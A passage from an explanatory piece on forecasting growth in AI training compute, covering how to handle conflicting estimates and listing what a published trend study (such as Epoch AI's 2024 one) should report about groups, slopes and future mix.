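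If the two methods give very different answers, as with 10,800 and 1,180 units, there is little reason to average them. The analyst should find the assumption that causes the gap, which in that example is how long the fast segment keeps doubling.

### What a published trend should report

Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute ends with a useful table listing each group, its period and its growth rate with an interval. A reader who wants to check for a composition effect or make a new forecast needs somewhat more:

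- **Groups:** the rule that assigns a system to a group, whether anyone could apply it before measuring the outcome, and which systems the analyst left out.
- **Counts and shares by year:** the number of systems in each group, and each group's share of sales or spending if the forecast is about a total.
- **Group slopes:** the growth rate of each group in OOMs a year, with an interval and the dates it covers.
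- **Pooled slope:** the growth rate with the groups ignored, and how much of it comes from the changing mix.
- **Assumed future mix:** each group's share at the forecast date, the limits on those shares, and the forecast under at least one other plausible mix.
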